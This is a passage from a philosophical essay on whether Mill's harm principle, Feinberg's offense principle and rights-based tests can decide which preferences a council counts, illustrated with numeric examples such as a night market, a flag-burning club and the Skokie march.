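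The concession does not help the seventy, because an exception would depend on what the evil is, not on how many people object to it. But it does make the rule harder for outsiders to check, because when a banned practice harmed or seriously offended no one, the lawmaker can now call it an exception.

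## Mill's harm principle as a rule for counting preferences

Hart and Ten both drew on John Stuart Mill to argue against Devlin, and both wanted to leave a majority's disapproval out of the case for a law. Mill's principle, set out in *On Liberty* (1859), limits what people with power may do to an individual. It does not cover adding up preferences, so anyone who wants to use it to filter them has to extend it.

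### What the principle governs

Mill held that society may use power against a person's will only "to prevent harm to others". The person's own good is not enough, and neither is other people's opinion that a different course would be wise or right. He counted both legal penalties and "the moral coercion of public opinion" as power, and the second worried him at least as much as the first. People may still argue with someone, warn him or avoid his company. Mill exempted children and whole societies that he considered backward.

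Mill thought that once someone's conduct damages other people's interests, society may ask whether interfering would promote the general welfare. Sometimes it would not, so showing harm is not enough to justify interference. Edwards, in *Harm Principles*, classifies this as a negative constraint, meaning that the aim of preventing harm removes an objection to coercion but does not itself give a reason for it. Feinberg, by contrast, treats preventing harm as a positive reason for a law, but not as the only one.

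### From coercion to counting

Ignoring a preference coerces nobody. If the council leaves a resident's opinion out of its sum, he pays no fine and can still hold and voice that opinion. Mill's principle limits only coercion, so it neither forbids the council to ignore him nor requires it to.

Having a preference is also different from acting on it. A man who would like to foul the town's water harms no one until he acts on that wish, and Mill put thought and feeling first among the liberties he wanted to protect. Jacobson (2000), in *Mill on Liberty, Speech, and the Free Society*, argues that this protection covered the expression of any opinion or sentiment, even a harmful one, and that Mill refused to weigh the benefits of tolerating a particular opinion against those of censoring it.

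These are good objections to a filter that punishes people for bad wishes, but they are weaker when the sum leads to an order that someone has to obey. If a council bans a market after adding up preferences, the police will turn traders away, and the preferences it counted are part of the reason. Mill limited the purposes for which society may use power, so it matters to his principle which preferences were counted. In The Victorian Web's *The Traditional Interpretation*, Ten argues that Mill wanted above all to rule out certain reasons for interfering, such as the majority's dislike of what someone does. Giving a preference no weight is one way to rule it out as a reason.

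How far the principle transfers also depends on why one accepts it. Edwards sketches two arguments for it. According to the grievance argument, the state has no right to impose a duty on someone unless breaking it would give another person a grievance, and only harm or the risk of harm does that. Someone who accepts this argument has a reason to exclude mere disapproval when counting preferences to decide whether to impose a duty. The clumsiness argument is based on the damage done by tools such as the criminal law, including imprisonment, failed prosecutions and the innocent activities people give up for fear of being charged. This is a reason to be wary of bans, but it does not show that a council should ignore disapproval when it uses a gentler tool, such as a subsidy.

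Mill's principle works only partly as a rule for counting preferences, because it covers only decisions that restrict someone. If a town is choosing between two designs for a fountain, the principle gives it no reason to ignore anyone's taste, however snobbish.

### The night market

The principle can filter preferences in two ways. On the exclusion reading, the council leaves out any preference whose satisfaction would harm others. On the admission reading, it counts a preference toward restricting someone's conduct only if the preference is based on harm that the restriction would prevent.

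Suppose a town council is deciding whether to allow a night market on an empty lot. The market is worth a total of 6 units to its traders and customers. Three residents want a ban. A nurse who starts work at dawn would lose sleep, a loss he rates at 3 units. A landlord despises the sort of people who would shop there and values keeping them away at 4 units. A builder wants the lot empty so he can dump waste on it, which would be worth 2 units to him and would pollute his neighbors' water.

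| Rule | Who counts toward a ban | Total for a ban | Value of the market | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | Nurse, landlord, builder | 9 | 6 | Ban |
| Exclusion reading | Nurse, landlord | 7 | 6 | Ban |
| Admission reading | Nurse | 3 | 6 | Market opens |

The exclusion reading drops only the builder's preference. The landlord's contempt still counts in full and decides the result, because an empty lot would satisfy her without polluting anyone's water. The admission reading gives neither preference any weight toward a ban, because neither person is objecting to harm the market would cause.

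One could object that a ban would harm the traders and customers, so the exclusion reading should drop the landlord's preference as well. Mill gives this some support, because in a passage that Ten quotes in The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire*, he counted wrongful interference with people's freedom as one way of hurting them. But the ban that the nurse wants would interfere with the same people. To drop the landlord's preference and keep the nurse's, the council has to decide whose reason would make the interference wrongful, which requires something like the admission reading.

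The exclusion reading has another problem. If lost sleep is a harm, satisfying the traders' wish for a market would harm the nurse, so their preference is excluded too and the council bans the market without weighing anything. The council can avoid this by declaring lost sleep too slight to count as harm. But under the admission reading, that declaration would mean the nurse's preference doesn't count. A stricter definition of harm therefore leaves more preferences to be counted under the exclusion reading and fewer under the admission reading.

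Under the admission reading, the council could still count the landlord's discomfort when deciding whether to plant a hedge between her windows and the lot, since a hedge restricts nobody. The reading also has a gap, because its test applies only to preferences for restricting people. The council would have to count a resident's support for the market in full, even if he supports it only because he hopes it will keep the nurse awake.

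### The thief and the purse

Mill came closest to discussing weights in chapter four of *On Liberty*. He described a religious bigot who, when accused of disregarding other people's religious feelings, replies that they disregard his by persisting in their "abominable worship". Mill answered that there was "no parity" between someone's attachment to his own opinion and other people's offense at it. He compared the two feelings to an owner's desire to keep a purse and a thief's desire to take it.

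Mill discounted offense even when it was strong and sincere. He imagined a Muslim majority that wants to forbid everyone to eat pork, and he accepted that these people sincerely find the practice revolting and believe that God abhors it. He still thought the public had no business interfering with personal tastes. His test is simpler to apply than the filters Williams and Dworkin described, because officials only have to decide whether a feeling rests on harm, not whether it is irrational or has a proper moral reason behind it.

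The landlord is in the bigot's position, so the passage supports the admission reading. Ten takes Mill to mean that a majority's outrage does not count, however intense it is. Unlike the landlord, the nurse has a complaint about harm, which entitles the council to consider a ban. But if the landlord's 4 units could then be added to the nurse's 3, her contempt would decide the matter after all.

Mill's remarks about debt suggest that he would not have counted people's dislike of a man's way of life even when the man had harmed others. If a man cannot pay his creditors because of his extravagance, society may punish him for failing to pay them, but not for the extravagance. Mill thought the man would be just as culpable if he had put the money into a prudent investment instead.

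The exclusion reading fits the text less well. Mill never wrote that people's interest in a harmful activity stops counting. When an activity harms others, he asks what serves the general welfare, which includes the traders' livelihoods. He would presumably have ignored the builder's wish to dump waste, as he ignored the thief's wish for the purse, but he did not make this a general rule.

Some of what Mill wrote also fits poorly with the admission reading. He called trade "a social act" and defended free trade on separate grounds, so the traders might fall outside his principle. The customers, who are the ones the landlord despises, probably would not, because Mill thought that laws meant to stop people obtaining a product infringed the buyer's liberty. He also allowed the law to forbid public indecency, apparently because it offends people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's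 Moral and Political Philosophy* finds this impossible to reconcile with his general refusal to regulate offense.

### Why the landlord's dislike should count for nothing

The comparison with the purse works only if we already know whose purse it is. A utilitarian who counts every preference could ask why the customers' evening is their own business and not partly the neighbors'. Hare went further and defined harm in terms of frustrated desires. Ten points out that, on this definition, an innocent person harms a fanatic just by not doing what the fanatic wants. The landlord would then have a complaint of harm like anyone else, and the admission reading would exclude almost nobody.

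Mill could not simply reply that the customers have a right to be there, because he had renounced any appeal to abstract right independent of utility. The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, whom Jacobson quotes, did not see how a utilitarian could justify disregarding such injuries.

The argument Mill considered strongest is about knowledge. He thought a majority is more often right than wrong when it judges how conduct affects its own interests, but as likely to be wrong as right when it judges what is good for other people. The nurse knows how a bad night affects him, while the landlord knows little about what the market means to its customers. But she does know how much she dislikes them, and that dislike is what a preference aggregator would count.

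*Mill and the value of moral distress* (Waldron, 1987) argues that Mill must have regarded moral distress as a positive good. Mill valued confronting people morally and shattering their complacency as means to social progress, so he would not have wanted society to prevent the distress this causes. This is plausible when a new way of life forces a believer's convictions into the open. It is harder to see what progress comes from a landlord sneering at shoppers, and she might well keep doing it for years without learning anything.

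Jacobson looks for an interpretation of Mill on which offense can be a bad consequence without being a good reason to restrict someone's liberty. This is very close to the admission reading. It also needs an independent defense of those liberties, which Jacobson finds in Mill's ideal of a free society and the conditions for human flourishing. That defense gives a welfarist who does not share the ideal no reason to ignore the landlord. Ten, who is sympathetic to Mill, likewise concludes that Mill departs from utilitarianism here.

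On Jacobson's interpretation, the admission reading also protects too little. Suppose one stall sells pamphlets that drive some customers away from a local business. The business owner's wish to ban the pamphlets rests on harm, so the admission reading would count it toward a ban, but Jacobson's Mill would not let society prohibit an opinion on that ground. Protecting the pamphlets would require an output constraint as well as the filter.

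### Causing harm and preventing it

People sometimes prefer to restrict one person's conduct to prevent harm that someone else would cause. Commentators disagree about whether Mill's principle allows such restrictions. D. G. Brown argued in 1972 that it lets society interfere with a person's conduct only if that conduct harms others. David Lyons replied in 1979 that the interference need only prevent harm, whatever its cause.

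Mill thought society could compel people to give evidence in court or to save a life, and he tried to fit these duties into his principle by saying that people can cause evil by doing nothing. Ten explains that Brown doubted this works in every case. If one man pushes another into a river and a passer-by fails to help, the passer-by may deserve punishment, but the first man caused the drowning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes Mill's support for duties of rescue as evidence that he meant the broader principle of preventing harm.

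That breadth worried the philosopher H. J. McCloskey. Fishing seems to concern only the angler, but if society may interfere with an angler who keeps fishing while someone drowns nearby, then it seems that no activity is private. C. L. Ten replies that society would be interrupting the fishing to save the drowning person, which is different from prohibiting fishing because people disapprove of it.

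Mark Tunick revived Brown's view in 2024 with evidence from Mill's opposition to the Contagious Diseases Acts of the 1860s, which made medical examination compulsory for women the police suspected of prostitution. The Acts were meant to limit the spread of disease, but Mill told a Royal Commission that it was the client who infected his innocent wife. Tunick concluded that Mill would coerce only the person who proximately causes a harm, roughly the one whose act leads to it without anyone else's free choice in between.

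A reply to Tunick, *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention*, points out that Mill told the same commission that any examinations should apply "to men as well as women". If he had thought society could coerce only the clients, he should have ruled out examining the women. He had other reasons for preferring to target men, such as his belief that the examinations were more degrading to women. He also wanted tougher enforcement against people who receive stolen goods, although someone else does the stealing. This is good evidence against Tunick's version, but it does not prove Lyons right because, as the reply acknowledges, Mill may still have required a person to play some part in the chain of events leading to the harm.

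These versions give different results for the night market. Suppose a shopkeeper wants a ban because pickpockets would work the crowd. On Tunick's version, this preference doesn't count toward a ban, since the thieves cause the thefts and the council should pursue them instead. If it is enough that the market plays a part in causing the thefts, the preference counts. It also counts on Lyons's version. So would a wish to close the market just to free police officers for patrols across town.

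The choice of version matters most when the danger comes from people who hate the market. Suppose the landlord's friends threaten to beat up the customers. A ban would now prevent serious harm, so on Lyons's version preferences for a ban can count in full, including the hostile ones that the filter had excluded before the threat. Requiring only that the market play a part in causing the harm doesn't exclude them either, because the market provokes the attacks. Tunick's version does, because the attackers are the proximate cause. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Palmore v. Sidoti* when it reversed a Florida court's decision to remove a child from her mother, made partly for fear that other people's prejudice would hurt the child.

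Lyons's version, combined with the exclusion reading, would let a council drop a preference whenever ignoring it would prevent some harm. The council could leave a wish for a new bandstand out of the sum because the money might pay for an ambulance. The philosopher John Harris described a more extreme scheme, a "survival lottery" that might well minimize deaths by picking people at random and using each person's organs to save two or more patients.

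Ten is doubtful that Mill would have accepted the lottery on those grounds alone. In Mill's examples, society asks people for a brief interruption to prevent something grave, and he wanted them to share such sacrifices on "some equitable principle". Ten infers that nobody should have to give up more than each beneficiary would otherwise lose, and perhaps that the sacrifice should be much smaller. A council could add such a limit to its method of counting. The looser form would still allow the lottery, because the person picked would lose a life, as each patient otherwise would, but the stricter form would rule it out. Neither form would deal with the landlord's friends, because a customer's missed evening of shopping is a far smaller loss than a beating.

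An aggregator could follow Lyons on rescue and testimony, and Tunick when the harm would come from people who object to the conduct. The combined rule would be longer than Mill's "one very simple principle". It would also have a drawback if the police could not protect the customers, because the council would be ignoring a real danger to them to avoid rewarding the people making the threats.

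## Feinberg's offense principle

Mill accepted laws against public indecency but had no principle that justified them. Feinberg supplied one in *Offense to Others* (1985), the second volume of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*. If an aggregator adopts this principle, the objections of people who have suffered no harm may still count.

### What the principle covers

Feinberg used "offense" broadly. His list, reprinted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Questions on Feinberg, Offense to Others* (2023), includes disgust, shock, irritation, anxiety, embarrassment, shame and boredom. These states do not hurt, but everyone dislikes them. In a narrower sense, people take offense when they suffer such a state, blame it on someone's wrongful conduct and resent that person for it. The principle covers offense in the broad sense, but only when another person wrongfully causes it.

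Offense differs from harm, which Feinberg defined as a wrongful setback to someone's interests. A broken arm limits what a person can do for weeks, while disgust usually passes and leaves the person undamaged. People can also be harmed without knowing it, as when a thief empties an account they never check, but they cannot be offended without feeling it.

Feinberg's offense principle holds that there is always a good reason for a criminal prohibition if it would probably be effective in preventing serious offense to people other than the actor, and is probably necessary to do so. A prohibition is necessary if nothing else would work as well without doing more damage to other values. If a curtain would prevent the offense, for example, the principle does not support a ban. Even when the principle does support a ban, stronger reasons may outweigh it.

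Feinberg thinks a liberal should accept even that much because offense limits liberty in the same way a nuisance does, as Simpson (2018) explains in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*. A neighbor's piercing alarm may do no lasting damage, but nobody nearby can read or hold a conversation until it stops. Offensive conduct likewise "commandeers one's attention from the outside", so people have to drop what they were doing and cope with it. Preventing offense can therefore protect one person's liberty while limiting another's.

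Feinberg supported the offense principle with 31 short stories about a bus ride. The reader is on the way to an important appointment and cannot easily get off. Nearby passengers scratch a slate with their fingernails, eat vomit, have sex or smash the face of a corpse. None of them harms the reader, but Feinberg expected most people to agree that the law could justifiably stop at least some of them. Anyone who agrees already thinks that preventing harm is not the only good reason for a prohibition.

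The stories are persuasive partly because they take place on a bus. If the passengers did the same things in a locked house, they would not interrupt anyone's reading. The nuisance argument therefore supports restricting where and when people do offensive things much better than it supports banning those things everywhere.

### Weighing the offense against the conduct

Feinberg wanted lawmakers to weigh the seriousness of the offense against the reasonableness of the conduct. They would judge seriousness by three factors:

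- **Magnitude:** how intense the offense is, how long it lasts and how widely people would feel it.
- **Avoidability:** how easily people could escape the offense without serious inconvenience.
- **Voluntary exposure:** whether people chose to expose themselves to it. Those who did have little to complain about.

Five factors bear on how reasonable the conduct is:

- **Importance to the actor:** how central the conduct is to that person's way of life.
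- **Social value:** how useful the conduct is to others. Feinberg gave free expression of opinion a value of its own, whatever the opinion.
- **Locality:** whether people expect such conduct in that kind of place.
- **Alternatives:** whether the actor could do the same thing at another time or place and offend fewer people.
- **Spite:** whether the actor mainly wants to upset people, which makes the conduct less reasonable.

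Suppose an animal-rights campaigner wants to show strangers a half-hour film of a slaughterhouse, either on a large screen in a crowded bus or in a tent on the market square with a warning at the entrance.

| Factor | On the bus | In the tent |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | Intense for most passengers | Intense for some viewers |
| Avoidability | Passengers would have to get off | People can walk past |
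| Voluntary exposure | None | Everyone inside chose to enter |
| Importance to the campaigner | High | High |
| Social value | High, as political expression | High, as political expression |
| Locality | Passengers expect an ordinary journey | People expect campaigns on the square |
| Alternatives | The tent | Few that would reach strangers |
| Spite | None | None |

The test favors keeping the film off the bus and allowing it in the tent. The campaigner reaches fewer people but can still make the argument, and the passengers can travel without having to watch the film.

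This result is easy to reach because most of the differences support it. In harder cases, lawmakers need to know how much weight to give each factor, and Feinberg did not say. Simester and von Hirsch (2002), in *Rethinking the Offense Principle*, use begging as an example. Beggars have a great deal at stake and few alternatives, but under Feinberg's test these considerations can be outweighed. If begging irritated enough people strongly enough, the test could support a ban. A general presumption in favor of liberty makes that less likely but does not rule it out.

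Feinberg had earlier proposed a further safeguard in his 1973 chapter *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*. He required at the very least that the conduct be likely to offend almost everybody, and not just "some shifting majority or special interest group". That would stop a faction from banning whatever it disliked. It would give less protection to the small minority in Williams's town, where nearly everyone else shares the prejudice and cannot easily avoid seeing them. Under Feinberg's test, the minority's stake in living there should weigh very heavily, but the number of offended people also counts, so the minority's protection is less secure than under a rule that gives the prejudice no weight.

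### Profound offense and the Skokie march

A believer who hears that someone has desecrated an icon feels what Feinberg called profound offense. Unlike someone bothered by a bad smell, the believer does not object mainly to the interruption. People feel profound offense even if they witness nothing, and they feel it because they think the act is wrong, whereas with ordinary offense they think the act is wrong because it offends them. Feinberg therefore considered nuisance law an inadequate model for profound offense.

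The best-known case is a planned neo-Nazi march. In 1977 Chicago authorities blocked the National Socialist Party of America from demonstrating in a city park, according to MTSU's *Village of Skokie v. National Socialist Party of America (Ill) (1978)*. The party then announced it would march in Skokie, a suburb where hundreds of Holocaust survivors lived. Jack Miller Center's *National Socialist Party of America v. Skokie (1977)* puts the Jewish share of the population at 57%. The party planned for 30 to 50 people, in uniforms with swastikas, to demonstrate outside the village hall for about half an hour.

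The village went to court, where its attorneys argued that the sight of the swastika and the chants of "Sieg Heil" would be a physical attack on the survivors, as New Hampshire Public Radio's *Free speech doesn't work just when you agree with it* (2025) recounts. A county court issued an injunction against the march. An Illinois appeals court narrowed it to a ban on displaying the swastika, and the state's supreme court lifted that ban in January 1978. The judges accepted that survivors "tormented by their recollections" might have strong feelings about the symbol, but thought it "entirely clear" that this did not justify stopping the speech.

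Later that year, in *Collin v. Smith*, a federal appeals court struck down a village ordinance against spreading material that might incite racial or religious hatred. MTSU says officials had hoped to use the ordinance against the swastikas. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Justice Harry Blackmun dissented because he thought the Court should at least examine the residents' claim that the march was "taunting and overwhelmingly offensive". The party eventually rallied in Chicago and never marched in Skokie.

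The survivors have a much stronger case under Feinberg's test than they had in the courts. He wrote that the Jewish residents could not have escaped their feelings by shopping elsewhere, locking their doors, drawing the curtains or using ear plugs. He also held that conduct is unreasonable to the extent that spite drives it, and the party's leader, Frank Collin, had said he chose Skokie to offend Jews. But the march was political expression, and Chicago had closed off one of the alternatives. The balance seems to favor making Collin march somewhere else, but not silencing him.

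Cohen-Almagor (2020), in *Taking Profound Offence Seriously*, concludes more firmly that free speech should not have protected the march, because the survivors had an impossible choice between facing the swastikas and hiding at home while Nazis marched nearby. He would allow restrictions on speech only for offense so severe that it is morally on a par with physical harm. He would have judges consult psychologists and consider the speech's content, manner, intensity, duration and frequency, the speaker's intention, the circumstances and the likely consequences.

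Two parts of this proposal would cause problems for an aggregator. Cohen-Almagor says that racists' offense at a mixed couple has no force because its origins are "morally deficient". This protects the couple, but it requires someone to judge which feelings have respectable origins, which a narrow rule was supposed to make unnecessary. He also counts the risk that offended people will turn violent, citing the murders at the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. Counting that risk would reward threats, as with the landlord's friends at the night market.

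### Offense at what happens out of sight

Collin targeted the survivors, but people may also feel profound offense just from learning that strangers burn flags in a locked room. Hart had already argued that the law should not prevent such bare-knowledge offense.

Feinberg added that anyone who wants to punish harmless acts that nobody witnesses faces a dilemma, because they must rely either on the offense principle or, tacitly, on legal moralism.

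The offense principle does not support a ban on burning one's own flag behind a locked door, because it requires a victim whom the act has wronged, and the burning violates nobody's rights. People who want the ban could say that the thought of the burning upsets them, but this misstates their complaint, because they think the burning would be just as wrong if they had never heard about it. If they say instead that the law should stop the burning because it is immoral, whether or not it upsets anyone, they are making the legal moralist's argument, which a liberal rejects.

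Feinberg accepted that merely knowing about an act can sometimes wrong a particular person. His example is a widow who learns that scientists are smashing her late husband's face in an experiment. She has a personal complaint even if she never sees it. The survivors in Skokie were in a similar position, even behind drawn curtains. Feinberg also made an exception for people who advertise what they do indoors, such as the owners of an imaginary club with a neon sign offering cannibalism and incest. Passers-by cannot easily avoid the sign.

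In his 1986 review of the book, also titled *Offense to Others*, the political scientist Stanley Brubaker replies that the dilemma will persuade only committed liberals. Someone who feels profound offense at incest or the mutilation of a corpse may conclude that liberalism is mistaken if it cannot justify acting on that feeling. This is right, since the dilemma does not refute legal moralism, but it does stop a legal moralist from presenting a moral objection as a personal injury.

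On either answer, the council has nothing to add up. If the act doesn't wrong any of the people who have heard about it, their distress gives them no claim. If the complaint is that the act is immoral, the act doesn't become more immoral as more people hear about it.

Feinberg may not have followed the dilemma that far. According to Simester and von Hirsch, he admitted that a ban could be justified if enough people were upset by the mere thought of something done in private. In that case, a large enough majority can still prevail. Simester and von Hirsch would count conduct such as indecent exposure as offensive only if it had an audience, so the number of people upset by the thought of it would make no difference.

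Feinberg's opening definition causes a related difficulty, because it says that offending someone without justification or excuse is always a wrong. By that standard, people who hate flag burning could claim they were wronged because the burners had no good reason to upset them. To exclude this complaint, Feinberg needs a stricter test of when one person wrongs another.

### Counting the offended and discounting the offensive

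An aggregator could use the offense principle to let an offended person's preference count toward a restriction, which extends the admission reading of Mill's principle. Or it could use the principle to discount a preference whose satisfaction would offend others, which extends the exclusion reading. Feinberg's dilemma limits both uses but matters more for the second.

Suppose 12 members of a club burn flags in a rented hall, and each values the evenings at 5 units, for a total of 60. Eight people see the burning through the windows on their way home, and each dislikes this at 4 units, for a total of 32. Another 200 people have only heard about it, and each wants it stopped at a strength of 1 unit, for a total of 200.

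| Rule | Total for a ban | Total for the club | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all offense | 232 | 60 | Ban |
| Count only the witnesses' offense | 32 | 60 | No ban |
| Count only the witnesses' offense, but drop the club's preference because it offends the other 200 | 32 | 0 | Ban |

In the second row, the council follows the dilemma and leaves out the 200. It should consider curtains before adding the witnesses' 32 units, because a ban is unnecessary if curtains would work as well. If the council counts the witnesses, some of each witness's 4 units may be moral disapproval that the witness would have felt without looking in. A survey would probably not separate this disapproval from offense at what the witness saw.

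In the third row, the council excludes the 200 from one side of the sum but lets them decide what counts on the other. This gives them even more influence than in the first row, because their offense, however weak, removes the club's whole stake. An aggregator who accepts the dilemma therefore has to apply it to both uses, so the council may not drop the club's preference because of people who have only heard about the burning.

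Offense at a preference itself raises the same problem. A bus passenger can see what someone does but not what that person wants. If a resident votes to keep a minority out of town, others usually learn of it only afterwards, from a count or a survey. Their offense is mostly bare-knowledge offense, so the dilemma gives them no ground for having the vote discounted. Members of the minority are in a position closer to the widow's, because the vote is about them. They may have a personal complaint about a council that gives weight to their neighbors' wish to keep them out, as Goodin thought. But that complaint would be just as good if they felt no offense, so the offense principle does not explain it.

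The principle is more useful when people want to do something offensive in public. A council could discount Collin's wish to march outside Skokie's village hall because of the march's effect on the survivors and its spiteful purpose, while counting his wish to speak elsewhere. The council would not need to decide whether Nazism is false or wicked, but it would have to judge his motives and decide how much political expression is worth.

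The landlord by the night market is a harder case. Mill's principle gave her contempt no weight, but under Feinberg's she might claim serious offense because she can see the shoppers from her windows. Feinberg did not require offense to be reasonable, so the council could not dismiss her claim just because it was snobbish. It could reply that she can draw her curtains, that the shoppers mean her no ill will and that the market matters to them. These are good reasons to give her feelings little weight, but not to ignore them.

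### Is offense just a kind of harm?

In *No Offense! On the Offense Principle and Some New Challenges*, Petersen (2016) argues that the offense principle is unnecessary because offense falls under the harm principle unless we accept a special and implausible theory of well-being.

Suppose that to harm people is to lower their well-being. Disgust lowers well-being if well-being consists of pleasant experiences, and usually also if it consists of getting what one wants, since hardly anyone wants to feel disgusted. On objective-list theories, things such as health and friendship make a life go well whatever the person feels about them. Offense would be harmless on such a theory only if the list gave no weight to unpleasant experiences such as disgust.

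Feinberg had once held a similar view. In a 1973 passage that Simester and von Hirsch quote, he wrote that offensiveness is strictly speaking a kind of harm, but one too trivial ever to outweigh the harm of coercion. He later denied that people have an interest simply in not being offended, though he accepted that intense or prolonged unpleasantness could interfere with their other interests.

One could reply that not everything bad for a person is a harm. *Needs, harms, and liberalism* (McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi, 2025) defines harm as damage to people, or a change in their surroundings, that impairs their capacity to meet their needs. For citizens, this includes the capacity to form their own views about justice and about how to live. Someone shocked by a cartoon still has these capacities, and is probably using them when objecting to it. The definition separates offense from harm, but it also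 implies that a mild, brief pain is not a harm, which many people will find hard to accept.

Simester and von Hirsch have a better reply, because it works even if Petersen is right about well-being. They suspect that all offensive conduct worth criminalizing also leads to harm. If people regularly had sex on buses, for example, some passengers would stop riding and lose a useful way to travel. Simester and von Hirsch would still keep a separate offense principle, because lawmakers need to consider different things when they regulate offense. A separate beach may be a good solution for nudity, but nobody would excuse assaults on 15th Street because people can walk safely down 14th Street. Offensive conduct also often expresses a way of life, so banning it can signal to people that they do not belong.

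An aggregator has the same reason to keep the principles apart. If the council treated offense as ordinary harm, it might count the landlord's irritation alongside the nurse's lost sleep without first asking whether the landlord could look away. Petersen's argument does not require the council to do that, but it means the council cannot leave something out just by calling it "only offense." The 200 people who have heard about the flag burning are less happy because of it, and on Petersen's argument their distress may be a harm. But the harm principle, as Feinberg understood it, covers only harms that wrong someone, so the council can leave their distress out only if it can say why the club has not wronged them.

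## Tests based on the violation of rights

With an account of rights, the council could explain why the flag burners have not wronged the 200 people who only heard about them. The club may do as it likes with its own flags in a hall it has rented, and nobody has a right to have strangers share their reverence for flags. A rights test generalizes this reasoning by giving no weight to any preference that people could satisfy only by violating someone's rights.

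The word "only" matters because a preference counts if it can be satisfied without violating anyone's rights. A thief's wish to take a stranger's purse gets no weight, but his wish for more money counts because he could earn it. At the night market, the test excludes the builder's wish to pollute his neighbors' water. It includes the landlord's contempt for the shoppers, as long as nobody has a right to trade on that lot, so the preferences for a ban still outweigh those against it by 7 to 6.

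### A nap in a stranger's bed

The best argument for using rights instead of harm comes from the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein's *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006). Ripstein imagines a man who enters a stranger's house without permission, naps in her bed and leaves everything as it was. Nobody ever finds out. The man has wronged the owner without harming anyone, and Ripstein thinks any plausible liberalism would let the law punish him. Since the harm principle seems to forbid this, Ripstein would replace it with a "sovereignty principle", which limits state power by appealing to each person's independence. He took the name from Mill's remark that the individual is sovereign over his own body and mind.

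The case is especially awkward for the admission reading of Mill's principle. A council might plan to let walkers sleep secretly in holiday homes while the owners are away. Thirty walkers value this at 2 units each, and ten owners object at 5 units each. If the walkers leave no trace, the owners' objections don't rest on harm, so the admission reading discounts them as it would a busybody's, and the plan wins by 60 to 0. The rights test instead discounts the walkers' wish to use the houses without asking, and the plan loses by 50 to 0. The walkers' wish for somewhere dry to sleep would still count in favor of building a hostel.

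Edwards defends the harm principle by looking at the effects of the law instead of each act. If the law banned only harmful trespass, more people would enter houses that they wrongly thought were empty. Some owners would spend money on locks, and others would feel less able to enjoy their homes. Banning all trespass therefore prevents harm, even though some trespasses are harmless. Ripstein and others object that this gives the wrong reason for the ban, because the owner's complaint is that someone used her house without asking, not that other trespassers might frighten other people.

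Edwards doubts that the law should stop harmless trespassers if doing so would prevent no harm, because enforcement can hurt them and their families. That is a good reason not to punish them, but ignoring their wish to trespass when adding up preferences does not hurt anyone in this way. Ripstein's example is therefore more persuasive about which preferences to count than about what to criminalize.

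One could also widen the definition of harm. Edwards notes that, on Feinberg's account, an unnoticed trespass sets back one of the owner's interests. But it is hard to say what she has lost except the control over her house that her right already gives her. Duff warns that the harm principle becomes vacuous if its defenders adjust the definition whenever they want to punish a wrong. McLeod and colleagues, who define harm by people's needs, instead accept that protecting a right can justify coercion even when violating it harms nobody.

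### Filtering preferences or forbidding results

Rights usually work as output constraints rather than input filters. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick called them side constraints, which limit what anyone may do and are not goals to weigh against others. In a passage that Chang quotes, Nozick says that people fix some features of the world by exercising their rights as they choose. Society may then rank the remaining options, "if there are any choices left to make".

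Under a constraint like this, people's reasons for preferring one permitted option to another don't matter. Suppose a council can afford to light one of two footpaths. Lighting the north path is worth 50 units to its users, and lighting the south path is worth 45 to its users. Nobody has a right to a street lamp, so the council may choose either. But four men want the north path dark so they can attack members of a minority who walk home that way. Each values this at 2 units, which raises the total for the south path to 53.

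The law forbids the attacks, but the constraint does not stop the council from counting the men's preference about the lamps. A rights filter excludes that preference because the men want darkness only as a means to assault. The filter still counts the preferences of 40 other residents who would never attack anyone but who each get 0.2 units of enjoyment from the thought of the minority stumbling home in the dark, since their pleasure doesn't require anyone to violate a right. The table shows each group's effect separately.

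| Who wants the north path dark | How the council uses rights | North | South | Path it lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four attackers | As a constraint | 50 | 53 | South |
| Four attackers | As a filter | 50 | 45 | North |
| Forty gloating residents | As a constraint | 50 | 53 | South |
| Forty gloating residents | As a filter | 50 | 53 | South |

The rights filter therefore excludes malicious preferences only when they are preferences for violating someone's rights. Dworkin saw certain rights as a remedy for preferences about other people's lives, but a right doesn't protect anyone from those preferences in decisions it doesn't cover.

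### The prude and the book

Respecting rights can conflict with giving people what they unanimously want. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, began with matters that most people consider private, such as whether to paint one's walls pink or sleep on one's back. He required only that at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of options that differ solely in that person's private affairs. He proved that no method of social choice can guarantee even this much liberty and also satisfy the Pareto principle for every possible set of preferences.

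His example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, a prude and a man he calls lewd. They rank the three options as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it |
| Lewd man | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it | Nobody reads it |

The conflict takes three steps.

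1. Whether the lewd man reads the book or nobody does is his own business. He would rather read it, so that is better than nobody reading it.
2. Whether the prude reads the book or nobody does is the prude's business. He would rather not, so nobody reading it is better than the prude reading it.
3. Both men prefer the prude reading it to the lewd man reading it. By the Pareto principle, the prude reading it is better.

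The ranking now goes in a circle. Whichever option society picks, another one is better.

The third step requires the two men to agree, so ignoring either man's preference between those two options breaks the cycle. The prude would rather read the book himself than let the lewd man enjoy it, and the lewd man would rather have the book shock the prude than read it himself. If society ignores either preference, the first two steps determine the outcome and the lewd man gets the book.

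The rights test would not necessarily discount these preferences. If the prude can waive his right not to read the book, the two men could agree that he will read it, and no right would be violated. The test would then discount nothing, and the cycle would remain. If he cannot waive the right, reading the book would violate it even if he consented, and the test would discount both men's preference for that result.

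Sen's own answer relies on people's restraint. As Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara (2003) explain in *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights*, he imagined a liberal person who asks society to count only his preferences that fit with what others want in their own private affairs. One such person is enough to break the cycle. If the lewd man is liberal in this sense, he may still want to see the prude squirm, but he doesn't ask society to count that wish.

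This is an input filter that people apply to themselves, so no official gains power over anyone's values. But it works only if people choose to apply it, and the prejudiced majority in Williams's town may not want to. Sen also thought an outsider might decide that parts of a person's preferences should not count, which would give the outsider the power that critics of filters fear.

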